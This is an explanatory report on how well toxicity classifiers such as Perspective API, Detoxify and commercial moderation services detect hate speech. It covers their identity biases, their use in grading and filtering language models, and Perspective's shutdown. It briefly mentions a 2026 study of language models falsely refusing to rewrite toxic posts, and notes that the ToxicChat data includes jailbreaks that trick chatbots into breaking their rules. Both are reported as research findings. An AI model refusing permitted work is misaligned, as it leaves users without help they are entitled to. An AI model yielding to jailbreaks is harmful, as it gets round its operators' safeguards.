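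- ToxiGen, with 7,800 partly machine-written statements. Its hateful statements are mostly implicit hate, which means they contain no slurs or profanity.

For each service, they picked the output categories closest to the dataset's definition and used the highest score among them. They apparently counted a text as hateful if that score was above 0.5, the threshold they give for their error analysis. Each cell below gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate.

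| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3.3%, 20.9% | 42.3%, 20.6% | 21.8%, 55.0% | 1.2%, 75.4% |
| OpenAI | 17.1%, 25.6% | 41.1%, 8.9% | 9.0%, 53.4% | 5.6%, about 54% |
| Amazon | 7.5%, 8.1% | 44.2%, 20.0% | 12.9%, 25.1% | 7.2%, 51.9% |
| Microsoft | 20.4%, 28.1% | 61.2%, 10.3% | 32.0%, 42.0% | 16.4%, 63.9% |
| Google Cloud | 58.4%, 1.8% | 76.8%, 4.0% | 50.3%, 22.4% | 39.1%, 35.5% |

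The false negative rate of "about 54%" corrects the paper's printed figure of 33.2%, which doesn't fit the 70.3% accuracy the paper reports for OpenAI on ToxiGen. When half the texts are toxic, accuracy is 100% minus the average of the false positive and false negative rates. An accuracy of 70.3% and a false positive rate of 5.6% therefore imply a false negative rate of 53.8%.

Perspective had the lowest false positive rate on Civil Comments and ToxiGen, but it missed three quarters of the hateful statements in ToxiGen and more than half in SBIC. Google Cloud's service flagged more than half of the harmless texts in three of the four datasets. Amazon made the fewest errors on Civil Comments and SBIC, while OpenAI did best on HateXplain.

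#### How much depends on the threshold

The AUCs give a different picture:

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.972 | 0.702 | 0.739 | 0.829 |
| OpenAI | 0.869 | 0.873 | 0.811 | 0.872 |
| Amazon | 0.974 | 0.751 | 0.727 | 0.792 |
| Microsoft | 0.817 | 0.665 | 0.681 | 0.670 |
| Google Cloud | 0.674 | 0.522 | 0.662 | 0.650 |

OpenAI has the highest AUC on all three datasets from outside Jigsaw, and its results vary least. Perspective has the second-highest AUC on ToxiGen, although it misses more hateful statements there than any other service. It scores most implicit hate below 0.5 but still tends to score it higher than harmless statements. Because Perspective's false positive rate is only 1.2%, a site could lower the threshold and catch much more of this hate before false alarms became a serious problem.

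A different threshold would help much less on HateXplain. Perspective wrongly flagged 42% of the harmless posts there and missed 21% of the hateful ones, so changing the threshold would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

Amazon's results resemble Perspective's, with an AUC of 0.97 on Civil Comments and less than 0.80 on every other dataset. Training on Civil Comments, which anyone can download, would explain this pattern, but Amazon doesn't disclose enough about its training to confirm it. Its lead on that dataset may therefore not reflect how it handles new text. Its AUC on SBIC is also hard to reconcile with its error rates there, which would normally go with an AUC above 0.8.

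The researchers ran this test in March and April 2024 and got consistent results when they repeated it that summer. Any of the services may have changed since then. OpenAI's service ran text-moderation-001 at the time, whereas the 2026 survey by Hartmann and colleagues describes it as using the name "omni-moderation-latest" for whichever model is current.

#### Which groups the services handled worst

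Hartmann and colleagues calculated pinned AUC for each group. The metric's main flaw is that it varies with each group's share of toxic comments, but that doesn't matter here because half of every group's comments are toxic.

| Group mentioned | Perspective, Civil Comments | OpenAI, Civil Comments | Amazon, Civil Comments | Perspective, ToxiGen | OpenAI, ToxiGen | Amazon, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
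| Women | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Muslims | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Asian people | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Disabled people | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Jewish people | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Black people | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| LGBTQ people | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
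| Latino people | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

On Civil Comments, all three services had the most trouble with comments about LGBTQ and black people. Jigsaw's own researchers had found some of the strongest bias for these groups five years earlier. On ToxiGen, Perspective did much worse for some groups than others, while OpenAI's results were fairly even.

Perspective's largest drop between the two datasets was for Latino people, from 0.98 to 0.72. The Civil Comments figure comes from only 130 comments, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Possibly, open insults are easy to recognise whichever group they target, but a model can recognise an implied stereotype only if its training data included that stereotype.

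The paper also lists disabled and Jewish people among the groups that the services handled worst. This result is mostly due to Google Cloud, whose pinned AUCs on ToxiGen were 0.41 for disabled people and 0.49 for Jewish people. Half of the 400 statements about Jewish people were harmless, but Google Cloud flagged 385 of them.

#### Swapping one identity word for another

To test how much the services rely on identity words, the researchers made 34 pairs of words. Each pair matched a word for a marginalised group with one for a majority group, such as "gay" with "straight" or "Muslim" with "Christian". They put both words into the same sentence and compared the scores:

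difference = score with the majority word − score with the marginalised word

A negative result means the word for the marginalised group raised the score. In one example, "Being Muslim is fun" averaged 0.42 across the services and "Being Christian is fun" averaged 0.36, a difference of −0.06. The full test had 25,738 sentence pairs based on Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain posts.

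Words for LGBTQ people raised the scores in every service and in both sets of sentences. The average difference was −0.24 for "gay" but −0.05 for "LGBTQ+". Amazon had the strongest bias overall, against Muslims and Jewish people, and OpenAI had the weakest. The differences were generally larger in harmless sentences, because a hateful sentence already has a high score and an identity word can't raise it much.

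Words for black people and women had small effects on scores, and words for Latino people often lowered them. The results for race and ethnicity may understate bias, because the comparison was always with "white", which may also raise scores. "Being White is fun" averaged 0.33, while "Being Male is fun" averaged 0.18. The small gap between "black" and "white" may therefore mean that both words raise scores. The test also had too few sentences about disability to support a conclusion.

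A service might learn this bias from data like the HateXplain posts. Among the sentences the researchers used, 97% of those with words for Muslims were toxic, an even stronger imbalance than the one for "gay" in Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments.

#### Why the services made mistakes

Hartmann and colleagues also estimated how much each word contributed to the errors by hiding words in the misclassified texts and measuring how the scores changed. In Perspective's false positives on HateXplain, the words that raised the score most were "gay", "loser", "coward" and two vulgar terms. In the toxic ToxiGen texts that it missed, positive words such as "lucky" and "protect" were among those that lowered the score most. The analysis covered only errors, so it can't show how often the same words led to correct decisions.

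Two of the researchers then read 928 false positives and 1,086 misses and recorded the likely reason for each. The table gives the main reasons for false positives as a share of each service's errors.

| Reason | Perspective | OpenAI | Amazon | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless use of a slur | 23% | 13% | 16% | 16% | 5% |
| Harmless use of profanity | 6% | 3% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
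| Description of a hateful topic | 16% | 12% | 16% | 9% | 35% |
| Reply opposing hate speech | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
| Neutral mention of a group | 6% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 18% |
| Reclaimed slur | 0% | 10% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| The text was hateful after all | 13% | 10% | 3% | 2% | 3% |

Neutral mentions of a group caused a smaller share of false positives in Perspective than in any other service. This may be because Jigsaw added harmless examples to Perspective's training data, though the study can't confirm it.

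Perspective wrongly flagged some reclaimed slurs in Dorn and colleagues' test, so its 0% for them here doesn't mean that it handles them well. This category is also hard to separate from other harmless uses of slurs. The last row suggests that Perspective was right about 13% of its supposed false positives and the dataset's labels were wrong.

Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of each service's misses. Another 8% to 15% involved unusual or coded names for the target group, which were a particular problem for Amazon. These percentages are approximate, because the two readers agreed only moderately when they classified the same texts separately.

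Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Mihaljević and Steffen that found the same weaknesses in how Perspective handles antisemitism. Perspective recognised antisemitism only at a very basic level, struggled with implicit forms and often flagged replies that opposed antisemitism.

### Hand-written test sentences

Datasets of real posts mix many kinds of difficulty. Researchers can isolate each kind by writing sentences that test one skill at a time, though these sentences are simpler than most real posts. The results of two such tests of Perspective are now mainly of historical interest, because Jigsaw has since retrained the model.

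#### HateCheck, December 2020

For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 people who work on online hate at British, German and American organisations, and used their concerns to help design 29 tests. The final set has 3,728 short English sentences, 69% of them hateful. They tested Perspective using its identity attack score with a threshold of 0.5.

| Type of sentence | Correct label | Perspective's accuracy |
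|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | Hateful | 100% |
| Hate with profanity | Hateful | 100% |
| Implied insult, such as saying a group belongs in a zoo | Hateful | 85% |
| Hate with missing letters | Hateful | 74% |
| Hate with numbers in place of letters | Hateful | 68% |
| Hate using a slur | Hateful | 66% |
| Profanity without hate | Harmless | 98% |
| Neutral statement about a group | Harmless | 84% |
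| Positive statement about a group | Harmless | 54% |
| Reclaimed slur | Harmless | 28% |
| Reply that quotes hate to condemn it | Harmless | 16% |
| Rejection of hate, such as saying no member of a group deserves to die | Harmless | 4% |

Perspective correctly classified 89.5% of the hateful sentences but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 76.6%, not far above the 69% that a program would get by calling every sentence hateful. Two Hat's commercial service, SiftNinja, did much worse. It missed 91% of the hateful sentences, and its overall accuracy was 33.2%.

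Perspective seems to have flagged sentences with an identity word near violent or insulting language, regardless of what the sentence meant. That would explain why it classified only five of the 133 rejections of hate correctly. It may also explain why it caught 85% of the implied insults in HateCheck but only a quarter of the hateful statements in ToxiGen. The HateCheck sentences name the target group, whereas implicit hate often refers to it indirectly.

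Röttger and colleagues also found that Perspective was about 80% accurate for each of the seven groups they tested, including women and immigrants, which is good evidence against large differences in overall accuracy. But accuracy combines false positives and misses, so Perspective could still have flagged too much text about one group and too little about another.

#### SASS, a test designed to be hard for Perspective

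Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) wrote SASS, a collection of 250 sentences in ten categories, for their paper *Critical Perspectives*. Eight of the categories cover kinds of toxicity that they expected Perspective to miss, such as blackmail, sexual harassment and stereotyping. They compared Perspective with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

Perspective's F1 was 0.08, while GPT-3's was 0.61 when its instructions included several examples. For instance, Perspective gave "Boys are better at math than girls, it's just a fact" a toxicity score of only 24.6%.

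The gap greatly exaggerates GPT-3's advantage, because the researchers first tested most of the toxic sentences on Perspective and kept only those that scored below 0.5. They didn't similarly select sentences that GPT-3 got wrong. On 1,000 tweets from an existing hate speech dataset, the F1 scores were much closer, at 0.48 for Perspective and 0.52 for GPT-3.

The labels are also debatable. The three researchers rated the sentences themselves, and the toxic categories include sentences as mild as "You shouldn't think that way." About 72% of the sentences counted as toxic, so a program that flagged every sentence would have had an F1 of 0.84, higher than either model's.

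In SASS, Perspective flagged all 18 harmless sentences with swear words, whereas in HateCheck it classified 98% of such sentences correctly. This is probably because SASS used Perspective's toxicity score and HateCheck used its identity attack score. A site that tolerates swearing but not hate speech would therefore have been better off with the identity attack score.

### Random samples of real posts

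Most hate speech datasets contain far more hate than a normal day on social media, because researchers search for it. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a random sample of 240,000 tweets posted on 21 September 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and on average 0.7% were hateful.

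The researchers compared Perspective's identity attack score with up to five openly available hate speech models per language or country. They measured average precision, which is high when a model ranks hateful tweets above the others. A random ranking would score equal to the share of tweets that are hateful, and a perfect one would score 100%.

| Tweets | Perspective | Best open model |
|---|---|---|
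| French | 37.7% | 16.0% |
| Spanish | 34.1% | 11.6% |
| German | 18.8% | 19.3% |
| Portuguese | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| Indonesian | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Arabic | 10.2% | 5.8% |
| English, all countries | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| India | 42.9% | 7.8% |
| United States | 12.3% | 9.8% |
| Kenya | 9.1% | None available |
| Nigeria | 8.6% | 30.9% |

Perspective performed clearly better on tweets in French, Spanish and Portuguese and on tweets from India. The differences in English and German are well within the margins of error. Some country samples also contain very few hateful tweets, and the Kenyan sample has only 31.

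The definition of hate speech affects these comparisons. In Nigeria, the model that beat Perspective had an advantage because it was trained on Nigerian tweets, with a definition that partly shaped the *HateDay* labels.

#### Why the results are so low

Perspective's average precision in English was 95.1% on the HateCheck sentences but 10.1% on real tweets. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests greatly overestimate how well models work in practice. That fairly describes what moderators would experience, but average precision falls when hate is rare, so the drop doesn't prove that Perspective ranks real tweets badly.

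Suppose a hypothetical model catches 80% of hateful posts and flags 1% of all others. If half the posts are hateful, about 99% of its flags are correct. If only 0.4% are hateful, as in the English sample, 24% are correct, with the same error rates. Perspective's 10.1% in English is about 25 times what a random ranking would achieve.

The rarity of hate explains only some of the models' mistakes. On average, 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful, such as personal insults and swearing. Many of these would rightly count as toxic under Jigsaw's broader definition. Other false positives were replies that the annotators couldn't judge without the rest of the conversation, or neutral tweets that quoted hate speech.

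These results make automatic removal a bad idea, but the scores could still help moderators choose what to read. If moderators reviewed the 1% of tweets that the best model scored highest, they would find 20% to 40% of the hate in most samples. Finding more than 80% would require reading at least 10% of all tweets, which would have meant 5.1 million English tweets that day.

*HateDay* includes no other commercial moderation service, so it can't show whether OpenAI's or Amazon's would have done better on the same tweets.

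#### Incivility in Congress

Perspective also did poorly on tweets from the US Congress. According to the 2026 survey by Hartmann and colleagues, a 2025 study by Gervais, Dye and Chin compared its scores with human labels for political incivility. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33.

A difference in definitions could explain that result, though a threshold problem can't. A politician can accuse an opponent of lying or treason without using the rude language that Perspective detects. Whether an F1 of 0.33 is better than flagging every tweet depends on how common incivility was. If 20% of the tweets were uncivil, the two would score the same.

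### Where Detoxify stands

*Lost in Moderation*, *HateCheck*, *Critical Perspectives* and *HateDay* do not include Detoxify, so they don't directly compare it with the services of OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft or Google Cloud. *HateBench* (2025) tests Detoxify's original and unbiased models alongside Perspective and OpenAI's service, but on text written by language models.

The tests that directly compare Detoxify with Perspective on human-written text are small or specialised. Arhin and colleagues tested both on samples of 100 posts each from HateXplain and SBIC, and neither did meaningfully better than always giving the more common label. Dorn and colleagues found that Detoxify had more false positives than Perspective on sentences with reclaimed slurs, but they had chosen the original tweets partly for their high Detoxify scores.

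Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation service can be compared indirectly on HateXplain. OpenAI's service was 78% accurate in Hartmann and colleagues' test, while Detoxify was about 61% accurate in Arhin and colleagues' smaller sample. Around 60% of the posts counted as toxic or offensive in both studies. However, Perspective's accuracy was also higher in Hartmann and colleagues' test, at 71% compared with 62%, so differences in method or sampling could explain about half of the gap. Detoxify is probably less accurate than OpenAI's service on these posts, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

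#### Why agreement between tools proves little

*The Content Moderator's Dilemma* reports a correlation of 0.85 between Perspective's and Detoxify's scores. This is weak evidence that either tool is accurate, because they share training data and any mistakes they have in common can also raise the correlation.

Suppose 60% of the variation in each tool's scores reflects real differences in toxicity, 25% comes from mistakes the two tools share, and 15% comes from mistakes specific to each tool. If these parts are unrelated, the correlation between their scores is 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85. If the tools shared no mistakes, the correlation would be 0.60, although each tool would be as accurate as before.

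The lower correlation between Perspective and OpenAI's service, 0.72, may also be due to how the researchers scored OpenAI's output. That service doesn't return a toxicity score, so they used the highest score from any of its categories, which include sexual content and self-harm. A tweet about self-harm could therefore get a high score from OpenAI and a low one from Perspective without either tool being wrong.

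## How well do they judge chatbot conversations and text written by language models?

Perspective misses most harmful requests to chatbots at the usual thresholds, because people tend to word them politely. Its scores can show a large fall in the toxicity of text written by language models, but they are unreliable for comparing models that are rarely toxic. Detoxify has been tested less on this kind of text, and it gives nearly the same score to very different toxic texts. Using such classifiers to filter training text or steer a model also makes the model worse at handling harmless text by and about minority groups.

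### From comments to language models

Perspective became a standard way to grade language models through *RealToxicityPrompts*, the 2020 test of how often a model continues a piece of web text with something toxic. The researchers had at least 80 gigabytes of text to score in the whole project, too much for people to read, so they relied on Perspective at every stage:

1. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale.
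2. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. About 22,000 prompts scored 0.5 or more and counted as toxic.
3. Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt, each up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.
4. Perspective scored the continuations. The researchers reported the average of each prompt's highest score, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation at 0.5 or above.

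GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, wrote at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the non-toxic prompts. The much larger GPT-3 did so for 50%.

Repeated sampling makes these figures high. If every prompt carried the same risk, a model could reach 48% with only 2.6% of its continuations scoring as toxic. The classifier's mistakes add up in the same way. Suppose a model never writes anything toxic, but Perspective wrongly gives 1% of its continuations a score of 0.5 or more. If those errors are independent, the share of prompts with a "toxic" continuation is:

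1 − 0.99²⁵ = 0.22

A perfectly harmless model would appear to fail on 22% of prompts.

The researchers compared Perspective's judgements with their own on two samples of 100 texts, one written by people and one by GPT-2. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the human-written texts but 80% of the GPT-2 texts, and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65. Perspective was therefore less reliable on text written by a language model, which is what the benchmark uses it to grade.

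Short continuations account for some of the disagreement between human ratings and Perspective's scores. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* notes that 20 tokens may be too little context to judge, and that cutting a text off mid-word can leave a fragment such as "ass", which raises the score. Ratings and scores agreed better on longer continuations.

Other developers adopted the method anyway. Google used the prompts and Perspective's scores to test one of its language models in *GLaM* (2021). According to Hartmann and colleagues, the approach also became part of HELM, a suite that compares language models on many tests. Each new user had a reason to keep using Perspective because it made their results look comparable with earlier ones, even though Jigsaw's retraining changed the scores.

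Researchers also continue to use Detoxify to study language models. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to remove the toxicity from toxic posts. Detoxify's unbiased model generally gave higher scores to the posts the models refused to rewrite than to the average post. The refused posts may not have been more toxic, because identity terms may trigger refusals and can also raise Detoxify's scores.

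### Why Detoxify can't rank the worst outputs

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gave 30,000 of the *RealToxicityPrompts* openings to each of four language models and scored their continuations with Detoxify's original model. The aim was to find out whether models with similar average scores differ in how extreme their worst outputs are. Three continuations by one of the models, Mistral-Nemo, show why the scores are poorly suited to this:

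| Continuation | Detoxify score | Log-odds of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional violent threat | 0.9956 | 5.4 |
| Sports fan's rant about a losing team | 0.9951 | 5.3 |
| Account of passengers swearing at a driver | 0.9978 | 6.1 |

The scores differ by less than 0.003, and the violent threat doesn't have the highest score. All three texts contain strong swearing, which is probably enough to bring Detoxify's estimated probability that raters would call them toxic close to 1. A threat can then add very little.

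Scores squeezed against the upper limit of 1 also distort statistics about extreme outputs. Zhou's remedy is to convert each score to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(score / (1 − score))

The conversion spreads out the values near 1, and the apparent evidence of unusually extreme outputs disappeared after it was applied. But it keeps the texts in the same order, so the quarrel with the driver still ranks above the violent threat. To rank outputs by severity, researchers need human ratings or a model trained to predict severity.

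The ceiling affects few outputs. Among the top 1% of Mistral-Nemo's continuations by score, 14% scored above 0.9, or about one in 700 of all its continuations. A study that only counts texts above 0.5 would not be affected, but the ceiling is a serious problem for anyone who uses the highest scores to find a model's most dangerous outputs.

### Polite but harmful requests

People mostly ask chatbots questions or give them instructions, whereas on social media they mostly state their views. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, tested how this difference affects toxicity detectors. They collected 10,166 prompts that people sent to Vicuna, an open chatbot, in March and April 2023. Four of the researchers labelled the prompts, 7.1% of which counted as toxic. The toxic prompts included "jailbreaks", which try to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, often with harmless-looking text.

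The researchers used half the prompts for training and half for testing. They tested Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, and versions of RoBERTa trained on different datasets. RoBERTa is the base network of Detoxify's unbiased model.

| Detector | Share of flags that were correct | Toxic prompts caught | F1 | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 90.9% | 2.7% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
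| OpenAI | 84.3% | 11.7% | 20.6% | 10.5% |
| RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw data | 57.1% | 19.0% | 28.4% | 4.7% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 83.5% |

Perspective's percentages are consistent with it flagging only 11 prompts, 10 of them toxic, in a test that contained about 370 toxic prompts. The test didn't include Detoxify, but the closest substitute, the RoBERTa model trained on Jigsaw data, missed 81% of the toxic prompts. The same network did far better after training on chatbot prompts, so the main obstacle was the training data.

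A user might ask a chatbot, "Could you please write a charming speech about why immigrants make bad neighbours?" The request contains no insults or swear words, and its tone wouldn't drive anyone out of a discussion, but the speech the user wants would be harmful. A low score may therefore be a reasonable prediction of how Jigsaw's raters would judge the tone, but useless as a warning to the company that runs the chatbot.

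Perspective's low scores still helped to identify non-toxic prompts. To save work, Lin and colleagues treated prompts that scored below about 0.04 as non-toxic without reading them. This removed 4,668 of the first 7,599 prompts, and in a trial with human labels it missed one of 48 toxic ones. A site using that threshold could have caught nearly all the toxic prompts, but would have had to review about 39% of all prompts, most of them harmless.

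These results are from 2023, and both services have changed since. Researchers still use the prompts to test newer detectors. *Llama Guard* (2023), which introduced a language model that checks chatbot conversations, used them as one of two public benchmarks. Its developers put the benchmark's definition of toxicity into the model's instructions.

### Harmful replies without rude words

A polite chatbot reply can also be harmful. Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Perspective and OpenAI's service in *Optimus* on two sets of conversations, each half toxic. The larger set had 12,000 offensive examples from Reddit, from conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots, and from a collection of unsafe chatbot dialogues. The smaller set had 2,200 examples of harm that is hard to recognise without the preceding message.

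Across the two sets, F1 averaged 70% for Perspective and 74.5% for OpenAI's service. Flagging every conversation would have given 67%, so these averages say little about how useful the services were. The error rates are clearer. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught 52% of the offensive examples and OpenAI's service caught 55%. On the harder set, the results depended heavily on the type of harm:

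| Toxic reply | Caught by Perspective | Caught by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a toxic message | 84.0% | 69.5% |
| Gives a biased opinion about a person or group | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| Fails to recognise a user's distress | 19.7% | 36.5% |

The last type includes replies to people who mention harming themselves. Suppose someone writes that they can't go on and the chatbot answers "Great, have a fun weekend!" The reply is dangerous because it ignores the person's distress, but it contains almost nothing that a detector of rude language would flag.

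Both services wrongly flagged less than 0.5% of the harmless conversations. But those conversations all came from a dataset of small talk between crowd workers playing assigned characters, so they included few of the quotations or heated arguments that usually cause false positives.

The conversations did contain enough evidence for a better detector to identify most of the offensive ones. Cheruvu and colleagues asked LLaMA-2-Chat, the safety-trained form of LLaMA 2, whether it was safe to continue each conversation. The 13-billion-parameter version flagged 86% of the offensive examples and 2% of the harmless ones.

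### Disagreement on real conversations

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, collected about a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats. They counted a message as toxic if OpenAI's service flagged it or if Detoxify scored it above 0.1, well below the 0.7 threshold that Unitary suggests. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of users' messages and OpenAI's service flagged 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both.

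Detoxify missed 38% of what OpenAI's service flagged, and OpenAI's service missed 54% of what Detoxify flagged. The researchers read some of the messages that only one tool had flagged and judged most of them toxic, so each tool missed a good deal of real toxicity, though the researchers don't give an error rate for this check. The definition of toxicity also matters, because 89% of the users' messages that OpenAI's service flagged were sexual, and a sexual request isn't necessarily rude.

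The choice of tool can change which chatbot looks most toxic. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used the same two tools and the same Detoxify threshold on conversations that people had shared publicly.

| Chatbot | Replies flagged by Detoxify | Replies flagged by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| Grok | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| ChatGPT | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Perplexity | 0.5% | 1.8% |

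Claude has the highest rate according to Detoxify, and Grok has the highest according to OpenAI's service. The collection has only 946 Claude conversations, compared with 102,740 from ChatGPT, so Claude's figures are less certain. People also choose which conversations to share, and they use different chatbots for different things. The table is therefore a poor basis for ranking the chatbots' safety.

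### What happens when classifiers shape a language model

#### Filtering the training text

A developer can remove documents with high toxicity scores before training a language model. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, DeepMind researchers measured the effects by filtering a large collection of web text with Perspective and training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each version.

| Documents removed | Share of documents kept | Non-toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation |
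|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% |
| Scores above 0.2 | 85% | 28% |
| Scores above 0.1 | 57% | 20% |
| Scores above 0.05 | 22% | 17% |

Perspective both filtered the documents and graded the outputs, but human ratings confirmed that filtering reduced toxicity. Filtering also raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. With the strictest filter, the model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

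Filtering raised the model's loss most on text about minority groups. The unfiltered model had almost the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about female actors. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the largest increase, although the unfiltered model had predicted them best. The unfiltered model already predicted tweets in white-aligned English better than tweets in African American English, and filtering widened the gap.

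A small change in loss doesn't rule out a serious bias, especially if a developer filters a model's outputs instead of its training data. If such a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a text of *n* tokens can rise by no more than:

maximum increase = −ln(ε) / *n*

If a filter let through only 1% of a model's 100-token texts about women, users would hardly ever see such texts, but the loss on them would rise by at most 0.046 per token.

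Filters also leave some toxicity behind. Cheruvu and colleagues added offensive conversations to the data used to train a LLaMA-2 chatbot. The chatbot then gave toxic replies to 50.8% of toxic messages, compared with 8.8% when the added data was harmless. Removing the conversations that Perspective flagged lowered the rate only to 29.0%. With the harder examples, filtering lowered it only from 59.6% to 51.7%. A classifier other than Perspective counted the toxic replies.

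#### Steering a model as it writes

Developers can instead use toxicity data to change how a trained model writes. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tried four ways of doing this with GPT-2, all based on Civil Comments. One of them, PPLM, applies a toxicity classifier to the network's internal values at each step and adjusts those values to make a toxic continuation less likely.

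The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. PPLM multiplied GPT-2's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. The move from news comments to tweets may explain part of both increases, but it doesn't explain why the second factor is about twice the first.

The dialect comparison was more closely matched, because each tweet in African American English had an equivalent in white-aligned English. Before any steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions. With a steering method called GeDi at a very strong setting, it was almost 400 times as high. That figure is an extreme case, but crowd workers also found a difference in the writing, preferring GeDi's text for staying on topic only half as often when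 the prompt was in African American English.

Xu and colleagues blame the training labels, which link toxicity with identity terms and African American English. Earlier experiments on classifiers make this explanation likely. But the team left training on better labels for future work, so their results don't rule out other causes.

### One tool as labeller, filter and judge

Hartmann and colleagues argue that these uses of Perspective form a loop. Researchers use its scores to label data for new classifiers and steering methods, developers use it to filter the text that language models learn from, and both groups then use it to evaluate the results. If Perspective wrongly gives a kind of text high toxicity scores, a model that has learned to avoid such text gets a better evaluation.

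In a hypothetical example, two models each write 1,000 passages, 10 of which are toxic and correctly flagged by Perspective. The first model's passages also include 50 harmless ones about gay people, and Perspective wrongly flags 10 of them. The second model never mentions gay people. The measured toxicity rate is 2% for the first model and 1% for the second, although they are equally toxic. Filtering the training text could produce the second model, which would score better on the benchmark.

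*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* reports that after the strongest detoxification, human raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". These results could occur even if Perspective had not become less accurate, because false positives make up a larger share of high scores when toxic text is rare.

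The same study found a dialect gap in Perspective's scores that didn't appear in human ratings. With the strictest filter, 22% of prompts in African American English led to at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic, compared with 14% of prompts in white-aligned English. Human raters gave the continuations average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error.

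The wider argument that the loop has spread and amplified these errors in widely used language models is an inference. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that it rests on qualitative evidence and their literature search, and that they haven't quantified it. The human ratings also limit the argument, because they show that filtering with Perspective removed real toxicity as well as harmless text. The results do support distrusting small differences between models that already score low.

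Human ratings can correct errors in the grading stage if the sample includes both high and low scores. The DeepMind researchers showed raters extra high-scoring passages, because a random sample would have contained very few, then weighted the ratings to compensate. Human ratings are also imperfect, since agreement between these raters was only fair (0.49, where 1 is perfect) and raters who don't know a dialect may share the classifier's bias.

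A second classifier is cheaper, but it helps only where its mistakes differ from the first one's. When the DeepMind researchers filtered outputs instead of training data, they used a separate BERT model to avoid both filtering and evaluating with Perspective, but they had trained that model on Civil Comments, so it probably shared some of Perspective's bias. The conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected show that OpenAI's service is a more useful check on Detoxify, although combining two tools also adds together their false positives.

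Using a second classifier doesn't expose the toxic text that both tools miss. Perspective and OpenAI's service together would have detected at most 14.4% of the toxic Vicuna prompts from 2023, even if they had never detected the same prompt.

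## What can replace Perspective API, and can old results still be checked?

No existing tool fully replaces Perspective API. Detoxify is the closest substitute for continuing earlier research in English, because it uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and its weights stay the same. Language models can apply any written definition, but they have their own biases. Researchers can still check an old result by scoring the original texts with another tool or labelling a sample by hand, if those texts survive. They can't reproduce the original scores exactly, because Jigsaw never let users choose an earlier version of Perspective.

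### The terms of the closure

Jigsaw will run Perspective API until 31 December 2026, and accepted requests for access and higher usage limits until February 2026. It offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced, demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen, and its own mission has changed.

The February deadline affected research well before the closure. In their October 2026 study of toxicity labelling, Yue and Vance used Detoxify in place of Perspective because Perspective no longer accepted new users. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its models for each language, its rating guidelines and its remaining score data. Unless Jigsaw releases the models, nobody will be able to score new text exactly as Perspective did.

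### How retraining changed old results

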